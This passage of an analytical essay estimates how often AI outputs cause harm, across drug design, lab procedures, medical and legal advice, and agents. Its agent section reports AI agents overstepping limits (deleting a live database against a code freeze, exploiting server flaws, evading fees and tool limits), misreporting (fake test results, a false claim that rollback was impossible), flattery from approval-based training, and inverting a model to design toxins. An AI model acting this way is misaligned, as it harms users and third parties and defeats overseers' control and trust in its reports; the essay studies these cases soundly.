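Drugs must pass a much stricter test to be accepted, and there are records of what happened afterwards. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports on a study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues in *JAMA*. The study followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010, including 39 biologics (drugs that come from living cells), until February 2017, for a median of 11.7 years. It found 3 withdrawals from the market, 61 new boxed warnings (the most serious warning on an American drug label) and 59 public safety communications from the FDA. These affected about 71 of the drugs (32%).

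Companies developed these drugs because they seemed to work, and the FDA judged that their benefits outweighed their known risks. Nobody chose them for the harm they might do. If the stated harm is a serious safety problem discovered after approval, then h was about one in three. Even a selector who knew in advance which drugs would have such problems could therefore have only about tripled the chance of harm.

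Approval misses these problems partly because trials are small and short. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, notes that most of the trials behind approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. Suppose a drug destroys the liver of one patient in 1,000. A trial that gives it to 1,000 people has a 37% chance of finding no such case. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 will lose their livers. A six-month trial of any size would also miss harms that take years to develop.

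The rate depends heavily on how serious an event must be to count. Withdrawal is the strictest measure, and three of Downing's 222 drugs (1.4%) were withdrawn. *How safe are new drugs?* counts 19 safety withdrawals among 528 drugs that Canada approved between 1990 and 2009 (3.6%). *Inconsistencies among European Union Pharmaceutical Regulator Safety Communications* found that 5 of 185 new drugs in the European Union (2.7%) left the market. The figure rises to 53 drugs (28.6%) if it includes those that led to an official safety letter to health professionals.

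Milder events are even more common. Downing and colleagues left out changes to drug labels, according to a summary on a BMJ blog. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* included them for American drugs for rare diseases. It found a safety-related change of some kind for 69.2% of the drugs, but a serious one, such as a boxed warning, for only 14.5%. The share of drugs counted as harmful therefore depends heavily on whether milder changes are included.

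Drugs that went through a faster approval process had more safety problems later. Brennan reports higher rates of safety events for drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA can grant on early evidence, and for drugs that it approved close to its own deadline. According to *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, drugs approved through accelerated routes are 3.5 times as likely to receive a boxed warning later. Of 52 cancer drugs in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, 36 needed some safety action, typically about two years after approval. A weaker test for approval would explain these results, but some of the difference probably comes from the drugs themselves, because accelerated approval is meant for serious illnesses, where doctors accept more dangerous drugs.

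A rate per drug is also very different from a rate per patient. If the 32% of drugs affected each seriously injured one patient in 10,000, and all the drugs had the same number of patients, about one patient in 31,000 would be seriously injured. Some of these injuries may be worth risking. One of the drugs for rare diseases left the American market in 2013 because it could cause life-threatening blood clots, but returned two months later because the benefits outweighed the risk for its small group of patients.

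Drugs designed with modern AI are too new for a comparison of this kind. They began to reach human trials only around 2020, and Downing and colleagues needed more than a decade of sales to reach their findings. A good result in an early trial can't replace that, because if 100 people take a drug and none of them has liver damage, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. AI could plausibly lower the harmful share by screening out toxic candidates before anyone makes them, or raise it by favouring unusual structures that toxicologists have little experience with.

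### A search run in reverse

The clearest case of targeted selection in chemistry began as preparation for a talk. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that an arms-control conference in Switzerland asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, one of the companies that had built models for CATMoS, how someone might misuse AI in drug discovery. The company's team had never considered the question. Its software normally penalised toxicity when searching for new molecules, and for this exercise the team made it reward toxicity instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 molecules that it rated highly toxic, including a known nerve agent and new molecules that appeared even more toxic.

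Reversing one preference was enough to turn a search for medicines into a search for poisons, which looks like strong evidence that harm comes from selection. But calculating a selection factor would require the share of highly toxic molecules in both the reversed search and a blind pick, and the published account gives neither. The 40,000 molecules could be nearly everything the search produced or a small part of it. The 2% of tested chemicals in the most toxic class can't substitute for the blind-pick share, because those chemicals come from a different source.

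The ordinary search would also be the wrong baseline, because it penalises toxicity and so already selects for safer molecules. A blind pick would come from a search that ignored toxicity. Suppose that such a search produced highly toxic molecules 2% of the time, the ordinary search 0.1% and the reversed search 90%. The selection factor would be 45, but comparing the reversed search with the ordinary one would give 900. The extra factor of 20 would come from the toxicity penalty, which is a useful safeguard but doesn't show how rare toxic molecules are.

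The team made none of the molecules, so the toxicity of the new ones is only predicted. A search for the highest predicted toxicity will find some molecules that are toxic and others whose toxicity the model badly overestimates. The ordinary search, which favors molecules predicted to be safe, will include some whose toxicity the model underestimates. The exercise also did not show that anyone could make the new molecules or that they would be stable enough to use.

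Random choice would not have protected against misuse in this case, because the people with the aim controlled the whole search, including its preferences. The team recommended, among other things, offering models through an online service and sharing the code only on request, which makes it harder for a user to reverse a preference unnoticed. Misusers could also be stopped when they try to turn a design into a substance. Many companies synthesise chemicals to order, and the team described this business as poorly regulated.

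### Procedures that work and procedures that are safe

The obvious test of a laboratory procedure is whether it gives the intended product, and many unsafe procedures pass it. Instructions that leave out the fume hood, the ventilated cabinet that draws vapours away from the chemist, give the same product as instructions that include it. Such omissions may do no damage for years. For example, a lack of instructions for a cooling failure does no damage until the cooling fails. The missing password checks in generated applications are similar omissions, and in both cases there are fewer ways to write the safe version than the unsafe one.

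To measure h directly, researchers would have to collect AI-written procedures that work and count how many would injure someone. The main benchmarks instead test whether models notice hazards. LabSafety Bench, one of the first, uses multiple-choice questions and open-ended scenarios about identifying hazards, assessing risks and predicting consequences. *PRISM* (2026), which presents a system for checking laboratory protocols in simulation, cites recent testing in which even the best models missed critical hazards in realistic scenarios more than 30% of the time.

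That figure is not the share of procedures that would cause harm either. If one procedure in ten involved a critical hazard, and a model missed 30% of those hazards, 3% of its procedures would lack a vital precaution. Some of the chemists who followed those procedures would already know to take it.

In *LABSHIELD*, Sun, Chi and colleagues (2026) test models on tasks that are closer to real work. They used a laboratory robot's cameras to photograph 164 tasks at a workbench, a sink and a fume hood, and asked models to spot what was unsafe, explain the danger and write a plan of action. The tasks have four levels of danger. The model should proceed at the lowest level, check or correct itself at the second, stop and alert someone at the third, and refuse at the highest.

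OpenAI's GPT-5.2 answered 76.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 92.0% for people, but only 50.0% of its plans passed, against 85.4% of people's. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 67.1% at the two highest levels of danger, compared with 94.5% for people. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored higher at those levels, at 77.1%, although only 42.1% of its plans passed. Sun and colleagues conclude that multiple-choice questions are a poor guide to how safely a model will behave in a laboratory.

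GPT-5.2's plans failed more than three times as often as people's, but the tasks were designed to contain hazards, so neither failure rate applies to ordinary work. A model can also fail by stopping unnecessarily, so not every failure would have hurt someone. GPT-5.2 also wrote some of the tasks, based on examples by human experts, which could have made the test easier or harder for it. Later models may well do better.

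Models scored much closer to people on a test of broader laboratory skill. In *LabOPBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 22 experienced contributors write 756 questions from real laboratory records, such as what a photograph of a flask shows and what the chemist should do next. On 100 of these questions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 43.5%. Five participants at PhD level averaged 45.9%, and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. With so few participants, the gap between the best models and the PhD group could easily be due to chance.

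The questions cover experiments from preparation to product analysis, and risk is only one of their topics, so these scores mainly reflect general judgement. They still provide a human baseline, which is modest because trained chemists also make many mistakes on hard questions. Laboratories limit the damage from mistakes with ventilation, small quantities and supervision. If an AI-written procedure goes through the same precautions, the relevant question is how much more often it fails than a colleague's would.

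One experiment in LabOPBench shows why a person reading such a procedure might not notice the problem. When Li and colleagues replaced the photographs with ones from other experiments, the models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%, so the models kept about half their score without the right evidence. Some of that remaining score was probably for sound general advice, but an answer can sound like good chemistry and still be unrelated to the actual experiment.

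### Checking procedures before they run

A laboratory could have a second model check each procedure, but models are not yet very good at this. *LabCompiler* (2026) presents a system that finds and repairs errors in laboratory protocols, and compares it with using models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 directly. The system classified 66.9% of errors correctly, only 2.0 percentage points more than the best of these models. Many of the errors would presumably spoil an experiment without hurting anyone, but a laboratory that relied on this check alone would misdiagnose about a third of all the errors.

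Automated laboratories have another kind of check, which can give a false sense of security. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an AI agent that chose which samples an instrument should measure and analysed the results. People designed and prepared the reactions and set the agent's limits. Before each action reached the instrument, software checked whether the agent had permission for it, but not whether the experiment was hazardous. The paper suggests adding a separate system to assess chemical hazards before anyone approves the limits.

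*PRISM* notes that two other automated systems, which carry out chemical research from start to finish, rely on people to verify safety before anything runs. The share of procedures that are harmful may therefore differ considerably between those the model writes and those the laboratory runs. If 5% of a model's procedures are dangerous and reviewers catch nine in ten of those, about 0.5% of the procedures that go ahead are dangerous. If the laboratory then removed the reviewers because it had never had an accident, it would run about ten times as many dangerous procedures as before.

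### The missing accident record

There appears to be no public record of investigators identifying an AI-written procedure as a cause of a laboratory accident, and none of these studies of laboratory AI describes such a case. Harm to people who followed a chatbot's health or household advice is a separate matter, because nobody had trained those people or checked their work.

The lack of reported laboratory accidents from AI-written procedures is some evidence that they are not very common. If one procedure in ten caused an explosion, chemists would have noticed by now. A more precise estimate would require knowing how many AI-written procedures laboratories have carried out and how likely an accident is to be recorded as involving AI, and nobody seems to have either number. If laboratories had carried out 10,000 such procedures with no accidents and perfect reporting, the 95% upper limit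 on the accident rate would be 0.03%. But an injured chemist may have copied the procedure into a notebook months earlier, and an investigator may never ask where it came from. If only one such accident in 20 were identified as involving AI, the limit would rise to 0.6%, or 60 accidents in 10,000 procedures.

Even a reliable count of accidents would miss most of the danger, because it leaves out procedures that a reviewer stopped and flaws that have not yet caused harm. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a review of AI systems that design and make molecules, recommends that evaluations record unsafe episodes, blocked actions and human interventions as well as successes. Combined with the number of procedures attempted, these records would show how often a model proposes something dangerous and how often people catch it. A laboratory could start keeping them immediately.

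## Advice: how often ordinary answers harm people

People who ask a chatbot for advice often can't check the answer the way a company can test a program before running it. Medicine has the best measurements of the resulting harm, because physicians can judge what would happen to a patient who followed the answer.

### Medical answers graded by physicians

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had written to a specialist for advice about a patient. It works like this:

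1. Eight AI models suggest good and bad ways to handle each case. After merging duplicates, the researchers have 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug.
2. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, separately rate each action from 1 to 9. A rating of 9 means that leaving the action out could cause severe harm, and a 1 means that taking it could.
3. A model being tested writes a plan for the patient, and an AI grader looks for necessary actions that are missing and harmful ones that are present. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

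The 2026 version of the study covers 20 recent general models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature before answering. Between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had a potentially severe error, depending on the system, and the clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

If the stated harm is a plan with a potentially severe error, and doctors follow every plan as written, these percentages are values of h. Someone who deliberately picked the worst plans could make such an error at most 34 times as likely with the safest system and at most four times as likely with the least safe one.

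Wu and colleagues warn against reading their figures as rates of actual injury. The grader often counted an action as missing when the plan only implied it, and many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might arrange anyway. But requiring three physicians to agree on severity lowers the count of severe errors.

A second test, *IatroBench* (2026), found the same pattern. All six models averaged above zero for harm from omissions, and the harm from bad recommendations was lower. GPT-5.2 scored 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for bad recommendations. The judge was a version of Anthropic's Opus, which was also one of the tested models and had the lowest omission score, so the ranking of models deserves some caution.

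Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because an incomplete plan can look like a complete one. Suppose 10% of plans contain a severe error, with omissions making up four in five of these errors and bad recommendations the rest. If a reviewing doctor catches 90% of the bad recommendations but only 30% of the omissions, the share of plans with a severe error falls from 10% before review to about 6% of those approved, and nearly all the remaining errors are omissions.

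### Patients' own questions

Patients write shorter and vaguer questions than doctors do. *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (Draelos, Afreen and colleagues, 2025) tested four public chatbots on 222 patient questions in late 2024. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had written each answer rated 5.0% of Claude's answers, 13.1% of Llama's and 13.5% of GPT-4o's as unsafe. Draelos and colleagues estimate that Americans ask chatbots more than 43 million medical questions a month, which would mean about 2 million unsafe answers at Claude's rate and nearly 6 million at GPT-4o's. Newer models have replaced all four, so these counts may be too high for today's chatbots.

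The physicians marked an answer as unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who followed it. When asked how to clear mucus from a child's throat, GPT-4o suggested water, soup or herbal tea, which is reasonable for a six-year-old but can kill a young baby. Suppose one in ten parents who ask this has a baby that young. The physicians would mark the answer as unsafe every time, but it would endanger only one child in ten. How often an answer endangers someone depends on who is asking as well as on the answer. The chatbot could have asked the child's age, and failing to ask such questions was the most common fault in the study.

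The chatbots usually failed on different questions, but their failures overlapped more than chance would explain. All four gave problematic answers, a broader category that includes unsafe ones, to nine of the 222 questions. If they had failed independently, this would have happened on about two. Asking a second chatbot therefore helps less than their individual failure rates suggest. Some of the overlap may come from the raters, though, because a single physician judged all four answers to each question.

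Even a correct answer can lead to a bad decision. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain invented medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what care they should seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. When given the scenarios directly, these models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time.

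Users often left out symptoms, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations. When users decided which suggestions to believe, they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random. On average a model suggested 2.21 conditions, of which 34.0% were correct, while 38.7% of the conditions in users' final answers were correct.

Small differences in wording also mattered. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues measured wrong decisions, not injuries, and some of those decisions would only have led to an unnecessary trip to hospital. Still, testing the models alone would have been misleading about diagnosis, because on their own they failed to name a relevant condition only about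 5% of the time, while the people using them failed more than 65% of the time.

### A case of bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes an injury that followed a chatbot's answer. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department because he believed his neighbour was poisoning him. A blood test showed too much chloride, but his other results did not fit that reading. With help from poison control, his doctors worked out that the test had registered bromide as chloride. Doctors once used bromide as a sedative, and large amounts cause psychosis.

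Within a day the man was hallucinating and tried to escape, so the doctors held him involuntarily and gave him an antipsychotic. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 230 times the top of the normal range. He recovered over three weeks in hospital and was still stable without medication two weeks after going home.

Once he had improved, he said he had read that table salt, which is sodium chloride, is unhealthy, and had decided to remove chloride from his diet as an experiment. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it instead of salt for three months.

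The doctors never saw the man's conversation with the chatbot. They report that he had read in it that bromide can replace chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, it included bromide in its answer. It said that context matters, but gave no specific health warning and did not ask why they wanted to know. Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* goes further than the case report by stating as fact that the chatbot suggested replacing the man's table salt with bromide.

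If the answer was about cleaning, it may have been correct and the man applied it to the wrong problem, but if it was about food, it was dangerously wrong. In either case, a warning against eating bromide might have prevented the injury, so this looks like harm by omission. Nothing suggests that anyone aimed to cause it.

A single case doesn't provide a rate, because nobody knows how many people asked similar questions and weren't harmed. The lack of similar reports doesn't show that such injuries are rare, either. This man mentioned ChatGPT only after days of treatment, and Draelos and colleagues point out that people are unlikely to search the victim's chat history after a catastrophe.

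### Rates in real conversations

In the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs, replace their moral judgement or take over important personal decisions. They excluded conversations in which the user showed malicious intent, so their results come close to a rate for ordinary use. They also looked for signs that harm had already occurred, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message Claude had written.

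OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) instead estimates how many users show signs of a mental health crisis. The table converts both sets of rates into counts. The Claude rows assume a service with 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues do. The ChatGPT rows assume 800 million weekly users, a 2025 figure that is probably too low now. Each additional 100 million users would add 70,000 people a week to the first ChatGPT row and 150,000 to each of the others.

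| What the classifier found | Rate | Expected count |
|---|---|---|
| Claude: severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% of conversations | 76,000 a day |
| Claude: signs that the user had adopted false beliefs | 0.048% of conversations | 48,000 a day |
| Claude: signs that the user had taken actions against their own values | 0.018% of conversations | 18,000 a day |
| ChatGPT: possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% of weekly users | 560,000 a week |
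| ChatGPT: explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million a week |
| ChatGPT: possible signs of heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% of weekly users | 1.2 million a week |

The first row counts conversations in which Claude's replies were themselves a problem, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot. The next two rows count apparent effects on users. Sharma and colleagues consider these counts underestimates because many people never return to report what happened. The classifiers are also imperfect, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

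The ChatGPT rows count people who may be in difficulty, regardless of what the chatbot told them. Many of the people in the two crisis rows would presumably have been in crisis without ChatGPT, and some probably got good advice from it. To count harmful answers, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly to them.

OpenAI published that figure only for a set of difficult test conversations. In those about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so the remaining 9% can't simply be applied to 1.2 million people to get a count of 108,000 bad answers a week. For real traffic, OpenAI reports that answers falling short of its standards became 65% less common, but it doesn't give the rate before or after. The clinicians who graded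 some of the answers agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so even a complete count would depend on who did the grading.

OpenAI's later update, *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), has the same gap. It reports that safe responses improved by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm, which could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

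Two other figures give a rough idea of how often answers to people in crisis go wrong. Williams and colleagues found that 5 in 100,000 of GPT-5.4's replies reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs. OpenAI estimates that about 10 in 100,000 messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If all the harmful replies were responses to such messages, about half of those messages would have received one. The true share is probably lower, because the figures come from different periods and a reply can also encourage paranoia in someone who shows no sign of an emergency. Still, the rate of harmful replies can be very low across all users and high among the people most at risk.

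The risk also varies by topic. Sharma and colleagues found at least moderate potential for harm in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. Since software made up about 40% of conversations, the overall rate understates the risk for someone asking Claude whether to leave a partner.

### Invented court citations

Legal advice, unlike medicine, has a public list of cases in which a particular kind of bad answer did damage. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, which people then cite in lawsuits. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. The list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that analysed it. A separate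 British list kept by a barrister, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), has reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases.

eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) reports that the count rose from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, or nearly three a day. From then until October 2026, the list grew by about five a day. Better detection could explain part of the growth, but eDiscovery Today doubts that it explains much, because people searching harder would also have found more cases from earlier years.

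These figures don't show what share of AI-written legal research is harmful, because nobody knows how many court filings contain it. The 2,184 cases would be about 0.2% of a million such filings, or about 2% of 100,000. The list also leaves out fabrications that nobody noticed, and it provides no human baseline because it excludes fake citations that people made up without AI.

Digital Journal's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that most of the people who filed invented material, both lawyers and people representing themselves, had used chatbots. Presumably few of them wanted a fake citation, since an opponent can expose one by looking it up, but they may have selected for one without knowing it. Suppose 10% of the cases a chatbot offers are invented, and 90% of the invented cases closely fit the user's argument, compared with 10% of the real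 ones. Half of the closely fitting cases are then invented, so a lawyer who picks one of them has a 50% chance of citing a fake, compared with 10% for a lawyer who picks at random from the chatbot's whole list. Picking the cases that fit best meets the definition of targeted selection, even if the lawyer's only aim is to win.

### Approval as a form of selection

Chatbots may go through a similar selection before release, because developers train them partly on which answers people approve of. If people prefer answers that agree with them, this training will favour agreement even when agreeing does harm.

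In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. The company later said that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Users in small trials before the release had seemed to like the new version. But OpenAI had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

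Sharma and colleagues looked more directly at user ratings of more than 500,000 conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm had more positive ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, often with signs of regret. Approval therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to harms that people notice but a poor guide to false beliefs, since people who believe a falsehood have no reason to complain. Because each rating applied to a whole conversation, the study can't show whether the same users would have preferred a more honest reply.

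When a conversation in this study distorted a user's beliefs, it was usually because Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought, and only rarely because Claude made something up. Most of these users also kept asking for confirmation and built on it when they got it, so they too were selecting, by continuing conversations in which Claude agreed with them.

A slight user preference for harmful replies could make them much more common over repeated training. Suppose 1% of replies are harmful, and users approve of 60% of those but only 50% of the others. Keeping only the approved replies raises the harmful share to 1.2%. If ten rounds of training each favoured approved replies to the same extent, the share would reach about 6%.

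One experiment suggests that the effect can be much smaller in practice. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite replies that weaken a user's judgement, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They then selected the replies that scored highest on a preference model, which is trained to predict which replies people will prefer. The share of replies that weakened the user's judgement hardly changed, so the selection factor was close to 1. This preference model was trained to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, and one trained only on users' ratings might have done worse. Sonnet 4.5 had also already been trained, so the experiment can't show how much earlier selection had shaped its replies.

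Unlike the lawyer's choice, selection during training changes the base distribution before users ask their questions, so picking a reply at random offers no protection. A developer has to change what the training rewards or test for harm separately from approval.

### The advice people would otherwise get

Refusing to answer can also be unsafe. Wu and colleagues found that if the doctor took no action, there was potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any model they evaluated. Consensus sampling returns nothing when models disagree, so it would carry that risk whenever it abstained and the patient had no other source of advice.

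The same study compared models with 101 American generalist physicians, each of whom wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. The physicians scored higher when they could use AI, but still lower than leading models alone. They often left out good recommendations that GPT-5.4 had given them. If they had adopted all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and GPT-5.4's advice. The score combines missing and harmful actions, weighted by severity, so it doesn't show how often the physicians' plans would have caused severe harm.

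Draelos and colleagues expect doctors to give unsafe answers far less than 5% of the time, because they can examine the patient and read the medical record. Nobody has measured that rate, and the physicians in the other study had only a written case, so the two studies don't conflict. A chatbot could answer a specialist's question on paper better than a generalist and still do worse than a family doctor who knows the patient.

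Many people who ask a chatbot would otherwise have searched the internet. Bean and colleagues included a control group whose members could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or their own knowledge. Compared with people using the models, the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition and chose the right level of care about as often. At least with these older models, the chatbots did not improve people's decisions.

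Whether chatbots reduce harm overall therefore depends on what they replace. Suppose that, of 100 patients, 60 would otherwise see a doctor whose advice leads to severe harm 3% of the time, and 40 would do nothing and suffer severe harm 37% of the time. About 17 patients would suffer severe harm. If all 100 instead followed a chatbot whose advice leads to severe harm 10% of the time, the total would fall to 10, but the number harmed among the 60 who would have seen a doctor would rise from about two to six.

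## Agents: damage done while carrying out ordinary tasks

An AI agent's output is the whole series of actions it takes on a task, such as answering email or repairing a website. The user usually accepts or rejects that output at the end, by checking whether the job got done. By then, it is too late to reject an email the agent has already sent.

This limits what a user can learn from h. A company never runs a program that fails its tests, so that program's flaws do no harm, but an agent that fails at its task has already acted and may have done damage. Suppose an agent attempts 1,000 tasks, finishes 800 and does damage in 8 of those, and also does damage in 20 of the 200 it fails to finish. Then h is only 1%, but 2.8% of all tasks end in damage, mostly in runs the user rejects. Failed runs may well be more dangerous, because a stuck agent tries things it would not otherwise need to try. The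 share of attempted tasks that end in damage is therefore the more useful figure for agents.

A company can check an agent's actions before they happen by having it ask permission for each one. But a person who has to approve 500 actions will probably stop reading them, and a command to delete a folder looks the same whether or not a copy exists. It is more realistic to require permission only for actions that nobody can undo, though which actions those are depends on the circumstances. Deleting a database may take an hour to fix if there is a recent backup, but may ruin the company if there isn't.

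### How errors build up

Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of doing damage and a task takes 500 steps. If the steps are independent, the chance that the task does some damage is

1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%.

To bring this down to 1%, the chance per step would have to fall to about one in 50,000.

Real steps are not independent, so the true figure can be far from 39% in either direction. Suppose all the risk lies in 1% of tasks, perhaps because only those give the agent access to live data, and each step in those tasks has a 10% chance of doing damage. The average chance per step is still 0.1%, but only 1% of tasks go wrong, and the agent does damage many times in each of them.

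Errors that carry forward can cause damage that tests of single steps miss. Suppose an agent does no damage while its beliefs are correct, but each step has a 0.1% chance of leaving it with a false belief, such as that a backup exists. After that, each step has a 2% chance of doing damage. About 36% of 500-step tasks would then end in damage, but a test of single steps that always started from correct beliefs would find none.

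Now suppose the agent also has an 18% chance of noticing and correcting a mistake at each step after making it. Only about one mistake in ten then does damage before the agent corrects it, and the share of tasks that end in damage falls to about 5%. Without corrections, the agent would have to make about a ninth as many mistakes to reach the same share. Training an agent to check whether its last command worked may therefore be easier than training it to make so few mistakes.

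### Two losses of data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. The *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm from AI, states that the agent reportedly deleted the live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. The agent also produced fake data and false test results.

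The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version of the data, would not work. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data anyway. If he had believed the agent, the loss might have become permanent, so the false statement was potentially more harmful than the deletion.

When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had "panicked instead of thinking", according to Tom's Hardware. This is weak evidence about the cause, because a model can produce a plausible reason for an action even when that reason played no part in it.

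Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. His company began automatically separating the development database from the live one, improved its rollback system and worked on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation is probably the most valuable of these changes because an agent without access to the live data can't delete it, even if it misreads or disobeys instructions.

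The software engineer Vanlightly describes a second case that became public a few days later. Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, a Google agent that runs commands on the user's computer, and asked it to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent continued as though it had worked. Each file it moved then overwrote the one before. The files were from Gupta's own experiments, so the loss was far smaller than the loss in the Replit case could have been.

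In Gupta's case, the agent made one mistake, about whether a folder existed, and every later command would have been reasonable if it had been right. A single check after the first command would have saved the files. Lemkin's case is harder to explain as a slip, because he had expressly forbidden the kind of action the agent took. In both cases, a current backup would have limited the damage even if nobody knew the cause.

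### Working around obstacles

Some agents do damage because they keep trying to finish a task after the permitted ways of finishing it have run out. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of action that Claude models took on real websites and servers:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have
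- reaching data that required a fee or an access token
- getting around limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had minimal real-world impact.

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, describes how the company found the workarounds. In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts, the records of what a model read, wrote and did during a run. It started with cybersecurity tests, then included other runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It first looked for incidents as severe as several break-ins it had already reported, found none, and then looked for milder ones. Anthropic did not publish the number of cases, the number of transcripts it reviewed or the share of runs affected, so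 outsiders cannot calculate a rate. The review was still under way, with a much larger pool of transcripts left to scan.

The tasks were often ordinary. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview was doing a scientific analysis and, when it could not reach a tool on a university's website, exploited a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. During a researcher's statistics project, Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

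Anthropic calls most of these cases "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot finish a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A workaround helps the task and is likely to recur whenever an agent with the same tendencies meets the same obstacle, whereas random errors would appear in unpredictable places and hinder the task at least as often as they helped. Running the task again, or asking a second copy of the model to check the first, may therefore give no protection.

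Persistence also differs from an aim to harm. Claude got around the state agency's restriction because it was after the data, and the agency lost its fee as a result. If the agency had waived the fee, Claude would have had no reason to get around the restriction, while an agent that wanted to hurt the agency would have looked for another way. One way to tell the two apart is to remove the obstacle, run the task again and see whether the harmful behaviour disappears.

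The acceptance test can make persistence much worse. Suppose an agent meets a fee it has no permission to pay in 100 tasks. In 70 of them it stops and tells the user, and in 30 it gets around the restriction and finishes. If the user accepts only finished tasks, every acceptable output is harmful, so h is 100% and choosing among them at random doesn't reduce the harm. If the user also accepts an honest report that the task is blocked, h falls to 30%, although the agent's behavior hasn't changed. A developer who rewards only finished tasks in training would select for the workarounds, much as a developer who rewards approval may select for flattery.

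### The false police tip

The best-known of Anthropic's cases differs from this pattern because the agent met no obstacle. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on a site run by the Philadelphia police, described an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. Claude wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, though the page contained no description of the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

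Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. Bot Mutiny quotes Anthropic's view that Claude appears to have been producing example content and was not trying to mislead anyone to achieve a goal, though the company says further analysis may change its view. On this account, Claude did what the task called for and treated a real murder inquiry as practice material. A longer list of prohibited actions would have stopped this tip, but the next random page might have had something nobody had thought to list.

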